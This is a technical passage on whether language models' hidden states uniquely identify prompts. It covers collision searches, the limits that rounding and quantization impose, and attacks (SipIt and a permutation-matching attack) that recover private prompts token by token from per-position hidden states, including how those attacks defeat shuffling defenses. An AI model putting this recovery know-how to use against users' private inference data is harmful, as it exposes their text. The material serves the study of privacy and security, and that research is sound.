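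Larger distances in later layers are therefore weak evidence that the model separates prompts better there. They make states easier to distinguish under noise of a fixed size, but floating-point rounding errors grow in proportion to the numbers, so normalized distance is a better measure of how well the states can be distinguished despite rounding.

The first layer probably also has such small minima because only one attention step has brought in information about earlier tokens, so two prompts that end in the same token can still have very similar states. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss found pairs less than 0.01 apart only in the early layers, and practically none less than 0.0001 apart in any layer.

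These models ran in bf16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighboring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. Two states with entries of that size are either identical or much more than 10⁻⁶ apart, so the strictest tolerance adds little to a check for identical states.

Models of the same family have similar normalized values regardless of size, while LLaMA models have consistently larger ones than Qwen models. This suggests that design and training matter more than the number of parameters. Distances did grow with model size in Gemma 3, but those distances were not normalized, and wider models can have longer states simply because the states have more entries.

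The normalized margin changes little for prompts of 16 to 512 tokens, but the estimated co-Lipschitz constant falls as prompts get longer. Von Strauss concludes that long prompts are in a more contractive regime, where changing a given number of tokens moves the state less.

The estimate only weakly supports this conclusion, because it is the first percentile of the ratios for 50,000 randomly chosen pairs. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so H is close to the prompt length. If the distance between their states stays at about the average length of a state vector, the normalized ratio is about 1/16 = 0.06 for 16 tokens and 1/512 = 0.002 for 512 tokens. The estimate would fall this way even if the effect of changing a single token did not depend on prompt length. Measuring that effect would require pairs that differ in only one or a few tokens, and a random sample contains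 hardly any.

While a small GPT-2 was trained from scratch, its normalized margin stayed at about 0.2 ± 0.04 and its normalized co-Lipschitz estimate at about 0.002 ± 0.0003, with no systematic change from initialization. The random initial weights therefore already separated typical prompts about as well as the trained weights did. Von Strauss suggests comparing the large models with untrained transformers and random embeddings, but leaves this to future work.

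### How much a sample can show

The same searches would also find no two identical states among random vectors. Suppose each prompt's state had length ρ and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two such states would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64. The distance between them would be ρ√(2 − 2cos), which is close to 1.41ρ for nearly all pairs. Among 5 billion pairs, the largest cosine would be about 0.1, so the closest pair would be about 1.34ρ apart. Two random vectors are close only if they agree in thousands of independent directions, which almost never happens by chance.

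The differences between the states of real prompts extend over many directions, although the states are not random. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) measured the typical distance from a state to its nearest neighbor in the middle layer of ten models, first using all d directions and then only the 128 to which the model's predictions are most sensitive. If the differences were spread evenly over all d directions, keeping only 128 would multiply the distances by about √(128/d), or 0.18 for d = 4,096. The observed reductions followed this rule closely across the ten models. Bell treats the rule as an empirical regularity because the differences are too uneven for his theorem to explain it fully.

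Other measurements suggest that states have much less freedom than 4,096 dimensions would allow. In the GPT-2 experiment with 1,000 continuations, Nikolaou and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of 16 to 21, compared with a width of 768. The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and remain within the cloud. (A curved surface can have few such directions locally and still extend over many directions overall, so this is compatible with Bell's result.)

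Even 16 dimensions are enough to keep a sample free of collisions. If N points are spread evenly in D dimensions, the chance that two of them are within a small fraction r of the typical distance is roughly r to the power D. With about N² pairs, the closest pair has

r ≈ N^(−2/D).

For D = 1 this gives 1/N², the same as for the random projection to a single number. For D = 16 and N = 100,000 it gives 0.24, so the closest of the 5 billion pairs would still be about a quarter of the typical distance apart. The sample would need about 10⁴⁸ points for the closest pair to be a millionth of that distance apart.

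Mistral's vocabulary allows more than 10⁴⁹ prompts of 11 tokens, far too many to run. If their states filled a 16-dimensional region evenly, some pairs would be closer than a millionth of the typical distance, while any random sample small enough to run would show wide gaps. This is only an illustration, because the states of all 11-token prompts probably have a higher dimension than those of one prompt's continuations. But it shows that the minimum distance in a sample can be far larger than the minimum over all prompts. For long enough prompts, near-collisions are unavoidable in any fixed number of dimensions.

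The sample also only loosely limits how often collisions occur. If one in a billion pairs of ordinary texts collided, 5 billion comparisons would produce five collisions on average, so much higher rates are unlikely. The same rate among the 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of two-token prompts in Mistral would mean 500 million collisions. The limit applies only to prompts drawn like those in the sample, and most token sequences do not resemble ordinary text. Von Strauss notes that finding no collisions among 100,000 texts supports injectivity but does not prove it.

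On ordinary text, the searches would have detected a model that regularly gave different documents the same state, for instance by discarding everything except the topic. They also show that AdamW and 16-bit arithmetic do not cause collisions often enough to appear in samples of this size.

### Searching for near-collisions on purpose

A more demanding search would select pairs of prompts whose states are likely to be close. The near-identical code files suggest trying prompts that end in repeated tokens. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that the states of a sequence and of the same sequence with its last token repeated become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that positional information fades with distance. They constructed such sequences from repeated digits and measured the convergence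 in Gemma 7B. Random sampling from text corpora would rarely produce such a pair.

Another approach is to swap tokens that the model hardly distinguishes. *TIDE* (2026) reports measurements on a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, using 250 template sentences and pairs of tokens that occur in nearly the same contexts, such as "their" and "there". The states of such pairs can be close together, and those of number tokens were still close in the final layer. The effect is stronger for tokens with poorly trained embeddings. The measurements are averages over sentences and do not identify the closest pair. The exhaustive continuation test already covers all such swaps at the last position for ten prompts, but not swaps at earlier positions, where the difference reaches the last-token state only through attention.

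A search could also minimize the distance directly. It could start one prompt with "yes" and the other with "no", then look for a shared continuation that brings their last-token states as close together as possible. The gradient of the distance with respect to the embeddings indicates which token substitutions might reduce it, and the search would keep those that do. Repeating this from many starting points would estimate how close a deliberate search for collisions could get. Failing to find close pairs would not prove that collisions don't exist, but it would be much stronger evidence than testing 5 billion pairs of unrelated texts.

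A complete search is possible for short prompts in small models. GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion two-token prompts, and a single modern GPU can run all of them through the smallest version of the model, which has 124 million parameters. A program can then find exact duplicates by sorting the states, or by computing a short code, called a hash, for each one and looking for repeats, so it doesn't have to compare every pair.

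As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an adversarial search of this kind for near-collisions in language models. Bell, for example, cites the absence of collisions among billions of prompt pairs as established and builds on it without testing pairs chosen to be close.

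## Where the guarantee stops: model parts outside the proof, rounding and long prompts

The theorem assumes smooth components, exact arithmetic and initial parameters from a continuous distribution. Released language models depart from all three assumptions. The conclusion still holds under some of these departures, but others provably give certain distinct prompts the same hidden state.

### Activation functions and expert routing

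Nikolaou and colleagues list the activation functions of 18 widely used models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. All 18 use SiLU, GELU or the gated variants SwiGLU and GeGLU, which multiply the activation by a second linear function of the same input. These functions are all real-analytic, and the researchers conclude that their theorem applies directly to the models.

That conclusion goes too far, because the survey covers only activation functions. Seven of the 18 models, including Mixtral-8x7B and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models. Most or all of their layers contain several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small router scores the experts at each position, and only the k experts with the highest scores run. Mixtral runs two of its eight experts. Suppose k is 1 and two experts would output 1 and 5 for the same input. If a tiny change in the parameters moves the first expert's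 score from just above the second's to just below it, the output jumps from 1 to 5. A function has no power series at a jump, so the proof does not apply as written. It also does not apply to Meta's OPT models, because they use ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

The proof can be repaired in both cases. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* suggests a general mathematical framework for ReLU without working it out, but a direct argument is enough at initialization. For a given pair of prompts, each parameter setting produces a pattern of which ReLU neurons are active and which experts run at every position and layer, and only finitely many patterns are possible. Within one pattern, each ReLU multiplies its input by a fixed 0 or 1 and the choice of experts is fixed, so the squared distance between the two prompts' states follows a real-analytic formula in the parameters. This formula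 is defined for all parameter settings, including those that produce a different pattern. The separating settings in the proof switch off every MLP, so every pattern's formula is positive there. Each formula is therefore zero only on a set of measure zero. Every collision is a zero of one of these finitely many formulas, so the set of collisions also has measure zero.

The training argument applies to any update of the form θ − ηG(θ), where η is the learning rate and G is smooth except on a set of measure zero. The update's Jacobian determinant is det(I − ηG′(θ)), where G′ is the matrix of derivatives of G. For a fixed θ, this is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so it is zero for only finitely many values of η. Therefore, for almost every η, the determinant is nonzero for almost every θ, and the update cannot map a set of positive measure into a set of measure zero. G can include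 ReLU kinks and switches between experts because the parameter settings that lie exactly on a boundary have measure zero. The repaired result holds for almost every learning rate, but it still requires an initial density over all parameters.

### Clipping and rounded weights

Developers often clip gradients to prevent very large steps. If a gradient is longer than a threshold, the optimizer shortens it to that threshold and keeps its direction. Von Strauss does not analyze clipping, but the argument above covers plain gradient descent with this kind of clipping, because the clipped gradient is smooth except where the original gradient's length equals the threshold.

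Clipping the weights themselves is more serious. If an optimizer forces every weight into the range from −a to a, two embeddings whose entries all exceed a will both become (a, a, …, a). Clipping therefore moves a region with positive volume onto a boundary with zero volume, so the proof fails. It is an open question whether collisions occur in models trained this way.

The proof also does not carry over directly to weights stored with limited precision, because a computer stores each weight as one of finitely many numbers, and a distribution over finitely many numbers has no density. In the earlier example f(x, y) = x + wy, two corners of the square collide if w is −1, 0 or 1. If w is equally likely to be any of 256 evenly spaced values that include these three, the probability of a collision is 3/256, or about 1.2%.

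Strictly, this objection applies to every model trained on a computer, even with 32-bit weights. Fine rounding likely raises the probability from zero to a tiny value, but no theorem gives an upper bound. Von Strauss describes injectivity under low-precision updates as an open problem.

### Equal embeddings

Independent random draws almost surely give every vocabulary entry its own embedding, but developers do not always draw embeddings independently. A developer who adds new tokens to a trained model might start all of them at the average of the existing embeddings. If two of these tokens never appear in the later training text, their embeddings stay equal. Neither token's input row receives a gradient from the prediction loss if the model has separate input and output tables. If it uses one table for both, the equal rows get equal scores and therefore equal gradients. Prompts that differ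 only in these tokens then produce identical hidden states, so the theorem cannot be extended to cover such a model.

Reserved tokens, which developers set aside for later use, may become indistinguishable because training text does not normally contain them. Even if their embeddings start out different, weight decay can bring them together by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. With an average learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step multiplies an unused input embedding by 0.99999. After a million steps, the embedding is about 22,000 times smaller, so an entry of 0.02 shrinks to about 0.000001. Two such embeddings still differ in exact arithmetic. But if the model adds a position vector with entries near 0.1 and stores the sum in 16 bits, rounding erases both embeddings and the model can no longer distinguish the tokens.

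Anyone with a model's weights can check for tokens with identical embeddings by sorting the rows of the embedding table. Such duplicates affect only prompts that contain those tokens, which rarely appear in ordinary text.

### Models without position vectors

The proof separates prompts of different lengths by giving their last positions different position vectors. Of the 18 surveyed models, only GPT-2 has such vectors. The others use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys in attention by an angle that depends on position. This makes the attention weights depend on the distance between tokens but does not change the value vectors that attention averages.

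In a standard rotary model such as Llama-3, the prompts a, aa and aaa have exactly the same last-token state for every choice of parameters. The state matrix has one row per token, and every row starts as the embedding of a. Attention averages identical value vectors, so the result is the same for any weights that add up to 1. The MLP maps identical rows to identical outputs, so all rows remain equal through every layer. This is the case in von Strauss's theorem where some pair of prompts collides at every parameter setting. The full state matrices still distinguish the prompts because they have one, two and three rows.

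Llama's tokenizer places a special start token before each text by default, which removes the collision. With equal attention weights, for example, the last position averages the values of the start token and a in the proportions 1:1 for one a and 1:2 for two. If the start token appears nowhere else, any two distinct prompts differ at some distance from the end. When their lengths differ, the shorter one has its start token where the longer one has an ordinary token. A proof for rotary models would require attention weights that pick out this difference for each pair. Finding them seems feasible, but the construction with position vectors does not provide them.

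### More prompts than bit patterns

Even if all these assumptions hold, a computer cannot store the real numbers that the theorem describes. A last-token state stored in 16-bit numbers takes up 16d bits, so it has at most 2^(16d) possible values. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ prompts of n tokens. If there are more prompts than possible states, at least two prompts must share a state. This happens when

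Vⁿ > 2^(16d), or equivalently n > 16d / log₂V.

The thresholds in the table follow from this formula by arithmetic and are not measurements.

| Model | d | Bits in the state | Vocabulary | Bits per token | Collision certain from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 12,288 | 50,257 | 15.6 | about 790 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | about 128,000 | 17.0 | about 3,900 tokens |

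Both thresholds are below the models' context lengths of 1,024 and about 131,000 tokens. For GPT-2, an average of about 10¹¹¹⁵ prompts of 1,024 tokens share each possible 16-bit state. With 32-bit states, the thresholds double. GPT-2's then exceeds its context length, so counting alone no longer shows that two of its prompts must share a state.

Collisions probably begin at shorter lengths, because hidden states do not use all bit patterns. The bf16 format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If the sizes of the entries vary by no more than a factor of 256, only about three of the exponent bits carry information. That leaves 11 useful bits per entry, and the thresholds fall to about 540 tokens for GPT-2 and 2,660 for Llama.

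However, most of the counted prompts are meaningless strings of tokens. Suppose ordinary text carries about 3 bits of information per token, so there are roughly 2^(3n) plausible texts of n tokens. The counting argument then guarantees that two plausible texts share a 16-bit state only from about 4,100 tokens in GPT-2, which is beyond its context length, and from about 22,000 tokens in Llama. These lengths depend on the assumed 3 bits, but they show why a guaranteed collision among all prompts need not involve two texts anyone would write.

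The counting argument does not apply to the full matrix of per-position states, because the matrix grows with the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, each additional token adds about 15.6 bits to the choice of prompt and 12,288 bits to the matrix. There are therefore always more than enough possible matrices for every prompt to have a different one. Rounding could still give two prompts the same matrix for some other reason.

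### How many outputs a model can produce

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, apply a similar count to a model's outputs. They allow the prompt to consist of m arbitrary vectors, which need not be the embeddings of any tokens. Let r be the largest size of an entry and ε the smallest difference between entries that the model can register. Each of the dm entries then has at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values. If the model always chooses the most probable next token, it can therefore produce at most

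(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. Once n is greater than m · d ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V, some sequences of up to n tokens are out of reach. With 2¹⁶ distinguishable values per entry, the factor multiplying m is again 16d / log₂V. The number of output tokens that one Llama-sized vector could control is therefore at most about 3,900, the same as the threshold for prompts that must share a state.

To find the practical limit, Meyer and colleagues used cramming, in which an optimizer adjusts the prompt vectors until the model reproduces a given text. They report that in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the length at which half of the sequences were reachable grew by about 137 tokens per added vector, for prompts of one to five vectors. The slides for their conference talk compare several versions of the theoretical limit with the measured growth in seven models. The tightest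 version is 4.6 times the measured growth for Pythia-1B, 10.7 times for Llama-3.2-1B and 10.8 times for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The abstract's claim that the limit is tight up to a factor of less than 10 therefore does not hold for two of the seven models. Part of the gap may come from the optimizer, which can miss a prompt that would work.

This count concerns outputs and does not identify prompts that share a state. For prompts made of ordinary tokens, a simpler count gives a stronger limit. There are only Vᵐ prompts of m tokens, so they produce at most Vᵐ different outputs. There are Vᵐ⁺¹ sequences of m + 1 tokens, so these prompts cannot produce all of them, even with unlimited precision.

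Meyer and colleagues also use their analysis to explain why transformers fail to copy long texts. Their explanation depends on a second result, which covers prompts of any length. For every model, there is some output length beyond which prompts can produce almost none of the possible sequences. The limit for a fixed prompt length is not enough by itself, because a prompt that contains the text is at least as long as the required copy.

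### Quantized weights and quantized states

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. Developers can quantize the weights, the hidden states or both, and these choices affect collisions very differently. A model with quantized weights is still a transformer, and it normally computes its hidden states in 16 or 32 bits. Quantizing the hidden states, however, rounds the vectors that need to remain distinct.

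Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they tested weights in an 8-bit integer format (INT8) and a 4-bit floating-point format (FP4). The table gives the smallest distance between two last-token states in the final layer.

| Model | 32-bit weights | INT8 weights | FP4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.274 | 6.597 | 2.281 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.136 | 2.692 | 1.748 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 8.780 | 20.956 | 18.368 |

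INT8 quantization more than doubles the minimum distance in all three models, but FP4 weights do so only in Phi, where the distance is 2.09 times the original. With FP4, it is 1.79 times the original in Llama and 1.54 times in Mistral, so the paper's claim that quantization more than doubles the distance does not hold for those two models. FP4 versions of two larger models, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-70B, had final-layer minimum distances of 8.759 and 3.975, but the paper gives no unquantized values for comparison.

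Quantization does not easily explain the increases. INT8 weights are usually closer to the original weights than FP4 weights, so the distances measured with INT8 should also be closer to the original distances, but in all three models they are further away. The runs may have used different samples or settings, and the distances are not normalized by the length of the state vectors. The measurements support the claim that the sample contains no collisions, but they do not show that quantization makes prompts easier to distinguish.

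Von Strauss ran the models normally in bf16, stored the last-token hidden states and then quantized them by rounding every entry to an evenly spaced grid. He found no collisions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The share of pairs with almost identical states also rose sharply in the last third of the layers.

The rounding method partly explains why 4 bits were too few. Von Strauss used one grid per layer, scaled to the largest entry R in any of that layer's states. With b bits, the distance between grid points was

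δ = 2R / (2ᵇ − 1).

Suppose the largest entry is 30 and most entries are around 1. The 4-bit grid has a spacing of 4, so it rounds all the typical entries to 0, and only unusually large entries can distinguish two prompts. The 8-bit grid has a spacing of about 0.24, so it preserves much more detail. Von Strauss notes that a separate scale for each coordinate could reduce the damage, so the number 1,713 is specific to this coarse method. He rounded the states only after the run, so his test does not show what happens when a model computes with rounded states throughout.

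A simple condition guarantees that rounding causes no collisions. Rounding moves each entry by at most δ/2, so it moves the entire state by at most √d · δ/2. If the margin is m, two states can meet only if at least one of them moves by m/2 or more. The states therefore stay distinct as long as

δ < m / √d.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, √d is 64, so at 8 bits the condition requires R to be less than about twice the margin, and at 4 bits less than about an eighth of the margin. Von Strauss reports that the 8-bit condition is consistent with there being no collisions at any layer, and that the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared.

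However, his estimate of the margin ignores the closest 1% of prompts, so their states could still collide even when the condition appears to hold. Failing the condition does not imply a collision either, because two states collide only if all 4,096 pairs of entries round to the same values, which is much stricter than being close overall.

### Long prompts with a repeated ending

Counting shows that some long prompts must share a rounded state, but not which ones. The theorem by Barbero and colleagues gives specific candidates: a long sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated. Their last-token states converge as the length grows, provided that positional information fades and attention scores are bounded.

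This happens because attention spreads its weight over more tokens as the sequence grows. With bounded scores, no single token can keep a fixed share of the total, so the extra token's share goes to zero and the other tokens' weights hardly change. The last position therefore receives nearly the same average in both cases. Both sequences also end in the same token, so the residual stream starts with the same vector at that position. The states are thus nearly equal after the first layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer. If the last tokens were different, the residual stream could keep the states apart.

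For example, suppose an attention head gives every token equal weight and outputs the proportion of zeros. For a sequence of n tokens that are all ones except for a final 0, this proportion is 1/n. Appending another 0 changes it to 2/(n + 1). With n = 600, the values are 0.0017 and 0.0033. If the layer adds each value to an entry of 1 in the residual stream, both sums round to exactly 1 in bf16, because the next bf16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. The difference between the sequences then disappears from this entry. In 32-bit arithmetic, this would happen only from about 34 million tokens. The states would approach each other even in exact arithmetic, but low precision makes them equal at much shorter lengths.

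The researchers measured the effect in the final layer of Gemma 7B, using prompts that asked the model to count the ones in a sequence. When the sequences contained only ones, the difference between the states approached machine precision at a length of about 50. With random digits, the difference also tended to shrink, but more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well separated.

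All of this is consistent with injectivity. In exact arithmetic, the difference between 1/n and 2/(n + 1) is positive for every n greater than 1, but it shrinks toward zero as n grows. Nikolaou and colleagues fix a maximum prompt length, whereas Barbero and colleagues let the length increase without limit. A model can therefore be injective at every finite length and still give two long prompts the same state after rounding.

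The theorem depends on its assumption about positional information, as Barbero and colleagues show with the attention scores 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The absolute differences between the resulting attention weights add up to about 0.92 at every length, so the two sets of weights never converge. Rotary encodings need not fade to zero, because they are built from periodic functions. The theorem therefore does not prove that all current models must behave this way, although Gemma 7B did on the tested sequences.

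Barbero and colleagues connect the result to failures of Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024. When they asked it for the last digit of a sequence of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. It did considerably better when asked for the first digit of a zero followed by ones. It also did better when given a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1, or when the sequence alternated between ones and zeros.

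In counting tasks, such as adding up ones, counting ones among random digits or counting how often a word appears in a sentence, Gemini's errors grew quickly as the inputs got longer, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The most common answer by far was 100, which suggests that the model often gave a familiar number instead of counting. If two sequences with different counts have the same rounded state, a model that answers directly from that state must get at least one of them wrong.

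A second theorem in the paper helps to explain why position matters. It bounds how much a small change in one input token can affect the last token's final state. The bound adds up all the paths along which information can travel from that token to the last position, each weighted by the attention along it. In a model with three layers and five tokens, the first token has 15 paths and the last token has one. Early tokens therefore have more ways to affect that state, which fits Gemini's better performance on the first digit. However, the derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input for simplicity. A large upper bound also does not guarantee a large effect.

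The evidence that collapsed states caused Gemini's mistakes is indirect. The researchers measured hidden states in Gemma, not Gemini, and the theorem compares sequences that end in the same repeated token, not a sequence ending in 0 with one ending in 1. The effect of the hint also suggests that the zero was still available in the per-position states and that the model failed to use it. Attention can pick out a single token at these lengths. If the zero's score is 10 higher than those of 299 ones, it receives about 98.7% of the attention weight.

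## Recovering a prompt token by token from the states at every position

Anyone who has the hidden states at every position of one layer, and can run the model that produced them, can recover the prompt one token at a time. Because attention is causal, the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens. Once the first t − 1 tokens are known, only the token at t is unknown. The search appends each vocabulary item in turn to the known prefix, runs the model, keeps the item that reproduces the observed state, and moves on to the next position.

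### A vocabulary of three tokens

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of a, b and c, with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its single layer has equal attention weights and adds to each token's embedding the average of the embeddings up to and including that position. The prompt is ba, and the observed states are (0, 2) at position 1 and (1.5, 0.5) at position 2.

| Candidate | State at position 1 | State at position 2, after b |
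|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| b | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| c | (2, 2) | (1.5, 2) |

At position 1, only b gives the observed state. With b at position 1, only a gives the observed state at position 2, (1.5, 0.5), which is the sum of a's embedding, (1, 0), and the average of the two tokens' embeddings, (0.5, 0.5).

This search takes at most six tests, while testing every two-token prompt could take up to nine. The gap grows quickly with prompt length. For a 50-token prompt and Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, searching position by position takes at most 6.4 million tests, while testing every complete prompt could take up to about 10²⁵⁵.

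The states in the last column are correct only if the token at position 1 is b. If the search had wrongly chosen a there, the three candidates at position 2 would give (2, 0), (0.5, 1.5) and (2, 1.5). None of these equals (1.5, 0.5), and the closest is 0.71 away. A mistake therefore affects all later positions, but it also shows up as a mismatch.

### The matching attack on private inference

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) described this search in May 2025, five months before the SipIt preprint. It examines schemes in which a third party runs a language model for a user without seeing the user's text. Three such schemes reveal hidden states in shuffled order, on the grounds that there are too many possible orders to try. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of the work,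 *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. That version states that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had described the attack before.

The attack assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, attention is causal, different candidates lead to different states, and the attacker's run of the model gives the same numbers as the original run. The last assumption usually fails on real hardware, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, and a GPU can add the same numbers in a different order each time. Even the correct token then gives a slightly different state.

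Thomas and colleagues therefore accept a candidate if the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries, is below a threshold. If no candidate passes, they take the closest one. Pal, Choi and colleagues explain in a blog post about the attack, *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, that the correct token may fail if the threshold is too low, and several tokens may pass if it is too high. If M tokens pass at each position on average, a search that followed all of them would have to cover about Mᴺ sequences for a prompt of N tokens. The researchers tuned the threshold for each layer on 50 prompts.

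The running time depends on the order in which candidates are tested. Thomas and colleagues used a language model to rank the vocabulary by how likely each token was to come next, and tested the most likely tokens first. This reduced the average number of tests per position from half the vocabulary to about 100. This ordering and the reuse of earlier computations together cut the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

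In a test on 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens, the attack used states from six layers each of Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The same model served as both the target and the ranking model, so the texts were chosen to be newer than the models' training data. The attack recovered every prompt exactly from all six Gemma layers and from Llama's layers 1, 6, 11 and 16. It missed one prompt in 1,000 at Llama's layer 21 and three at layer 26. Smaller tests with prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

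The rare errors mainly involved newlines, hyphens and accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". In these cases the ranking model put a wrong token ahead of the correct one, and the wrong token's state was close enough to be accepted. The correct token usually had a smaller distance, but the search had already stopped. These errors resulted from early stopping and do not show that two prompts had the same state. The closest pairs in the collision search by Nikolaou and colleagues also involved newlines, so newlines are probably among the hardest tokens to tell apart.

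Shuffling the states does little to stop the attack. If someone shuffles the rows, exactly one row still belongs to the first token and depends on no other token. The attack compares each candidate with all rows, removes the row that matches, and continues with the second token. If someone shuffles the entries within each row, the attack sorts the entries of both vectors before comparing them. In the toy model, sorting would make a and b indistinguishable at position 1, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) contain the same numbers. With thousands of different entries, two states are unlikely to contain the same numbers. Against both kinds of shuffling at once, the attack still recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of the prompts exactly in Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% in Llama, depending on the layer.

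### How SipIt searches

SipIt, short for Sequential Inverse Prompt via Iterative Updates, uses the same position-by-position search but chooses candidates with gradients. It needs the hidden states at all positions of one layer, the model's weights up to that layer, the vocabulary and a tolerance ε. At each position it repeats two steps until it finds a match:

- A rule, which Nikolaou and colleagues call the policy, proposes a token that the search has not yet tried at this position.
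- The program runs the model on the recovered prefix plus this token. If the resulting state is within a distance ε of the observed one, it accepts the token and moves to the next position.

The simplest policy tries the vocabulary in random order. The gradient-guided policy starts with a proxy, a vector of d numbers, and uses it in place of the unknown token's embedding. Because the proxy can vary continuously, the program can compute the gradient of half the squared distance between the resulting state and the observed one. It moves the proxy in the direction that reduces this quantity, then proposes the untested token whose embedding is nearest to the proxy.

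In the toy model, suppose the search has already recovered b and starts the proxy at (0.5, 0.5), which is equally far from the embeddings of a, b and c. The proxy produces the state (0.75, 1.25), while the observed state is (1.5, 0.5). The gradient is (−1.125, 1.125), and a step of size 0.2 against it moves the proxy to (0.725, 0.275), which is closest to the embedding of a. The program runs the model with a, obtains exactly (1.5, 0.5), and accepts the token after a single test.

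In a real model, the state depends on the proxy in a complicated way, so the first proposals are often wrong. The implementation caps the gradient's length at 1 to prevent large jumps. After every 50 proposals, it also moves the proxy to the embedding of the nearest untested token. Bad gradients can slow the search, but it still finds the right token because the policy never proposes a token twice and so eventually covers the whole vocabulary.

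Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SipIt recovers the exact prompt with probability one, under the same assumptions as their injectivity theorem. SipIt needs at most T|V| tests for a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of |V| tokens. The proof applies the injectivity theorem to the finite set of prompts formed by adding each possible token to the known prefix. With probability one, these prompts all have different last-token states, so only the true token passes the test when the tolerance is zero and the states are exact.

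The researchers describe this bound as linear time, but it limits the number of tests, not the running time. Each test runs a candidate through all layers up to the observed one. If the program doesn't store the intermediate results for the prefix, it has to process the prefix again for every test, so tests take longer at later positions. The gradient-guided policy also has to compute gradients and compare the proxy with every embedding. The researchers make the same distinction in an appendix and note that sorting the vocabulary can add further factors to the running time.

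The earlier attack, as Thomas and colleagues published it, stops at the first token below its threshold, as SipIt does, and scores the whole vocabulary only if no token passes. The SipIt paper incorrectly claims that the attack has to score every token before choosing one because it lacks an injectivity guarantee. SipIt differs from the attack in having a proof of injectivity and in the order in which it tries candidates. As printed, SipIt has no rule for a position where no token passes, although the appendix suggests starting with a small tolerance and raising it in that case.

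### Why the last-token state is not enough for SipIt

SipIt cannot recover a prompt from the last-token state alone, even though the injectivity theorem concerns that state. Nikolaou and colleagues say the theorem makes such recovery possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

The search uses the state at each position to confirm that position's token before moving to the next. If the toy search had only the state at position 2, it could not fix b first and would have to consider all nine two-token prompts. For 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, there would be about 10⁹⁴ prompts. The gradient would still give some guidance, but the search could not use intermediate states to check its guesses about early tokens.

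Even one missing state greatly increases the number of tests an exhaustive search may need. If the state at position 5 is missing but the one at position 6 is available, the search has to test the tokens at those positions together. In GPT-2, that means up to 2.5 billion pairs instead of about 100,000 separate tests.

Because SipIt has the states at every position, it avoids some of the collisions that affect last-token states. It avoids, for example, those between a, aa and aaa in a Llama-type model without a start token, and those that must occur among long prompts because there are more possible prompts than possible last-token states. SipIt still could not distinguish two tokens with identical embeddings.

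### How much noise the search tolerates

Observed states may contain errors from rounding, different hardware or deliberately added noise. Let hₜ(πv) be the state at position t when the token v follows the prefix π. The local margin is the smallest distance between the states of two different candidates:

Δ = min ‖hₜ(πv) − hₜ(πv′)‖ over all tokens v ≠ v′.

By the noise theorem, SipIt recovers the prompt if the error in each observed state is smaller than half the local margin Δ at that position. The true token's state is then less than Δ/2 from the observed state. Every other candidate's state is at least Δ from the true token's state, so it is more than Δ/2 from the observed one.

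In the toy model, the margin at position 2 after b is 1.5, so the error must stay below 0.75. Suppose the observed state is (1.7, 0.9) instead of (1.5, 0.5), an error of 0.45. The candidates a, b and c are 0.45, 2.02 and 1.12 away from the observed state. With a tolerance of 0.6, only candidate a passes. With a tolerance of 1.2, c passes too, and a search that tried c first would accept it. The rare errors in the matching attack arose the same way.

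SipIt uses the same tolerance at every position, which requires a slightly stronger condition than the theorem in the main text states. In the toy model, half the margin at position 1 is 1, so the theorem would allow an error of 0.9 there. To accept the true token, the tolerance must then be at least 0.9, which is more than half the margin at position 2. The appendix gives the correct condition, which is that the tolerance must be at least the largest error and less than half the smallest margin. A search that tests the entire vocabulary and picks the closest candidate needs no tolerance and works under the theorem's weaker condition, but it always requires |V| tests per position.

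An attacker normally does not know the margins, since computing one requires running the model on the true prefix followed by each candidate. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance from known prompts, or starting low and increasing it when no candidate passes. An attacker therefore cannot use the guarantee to determine in advance whether a given tolerance is safe.

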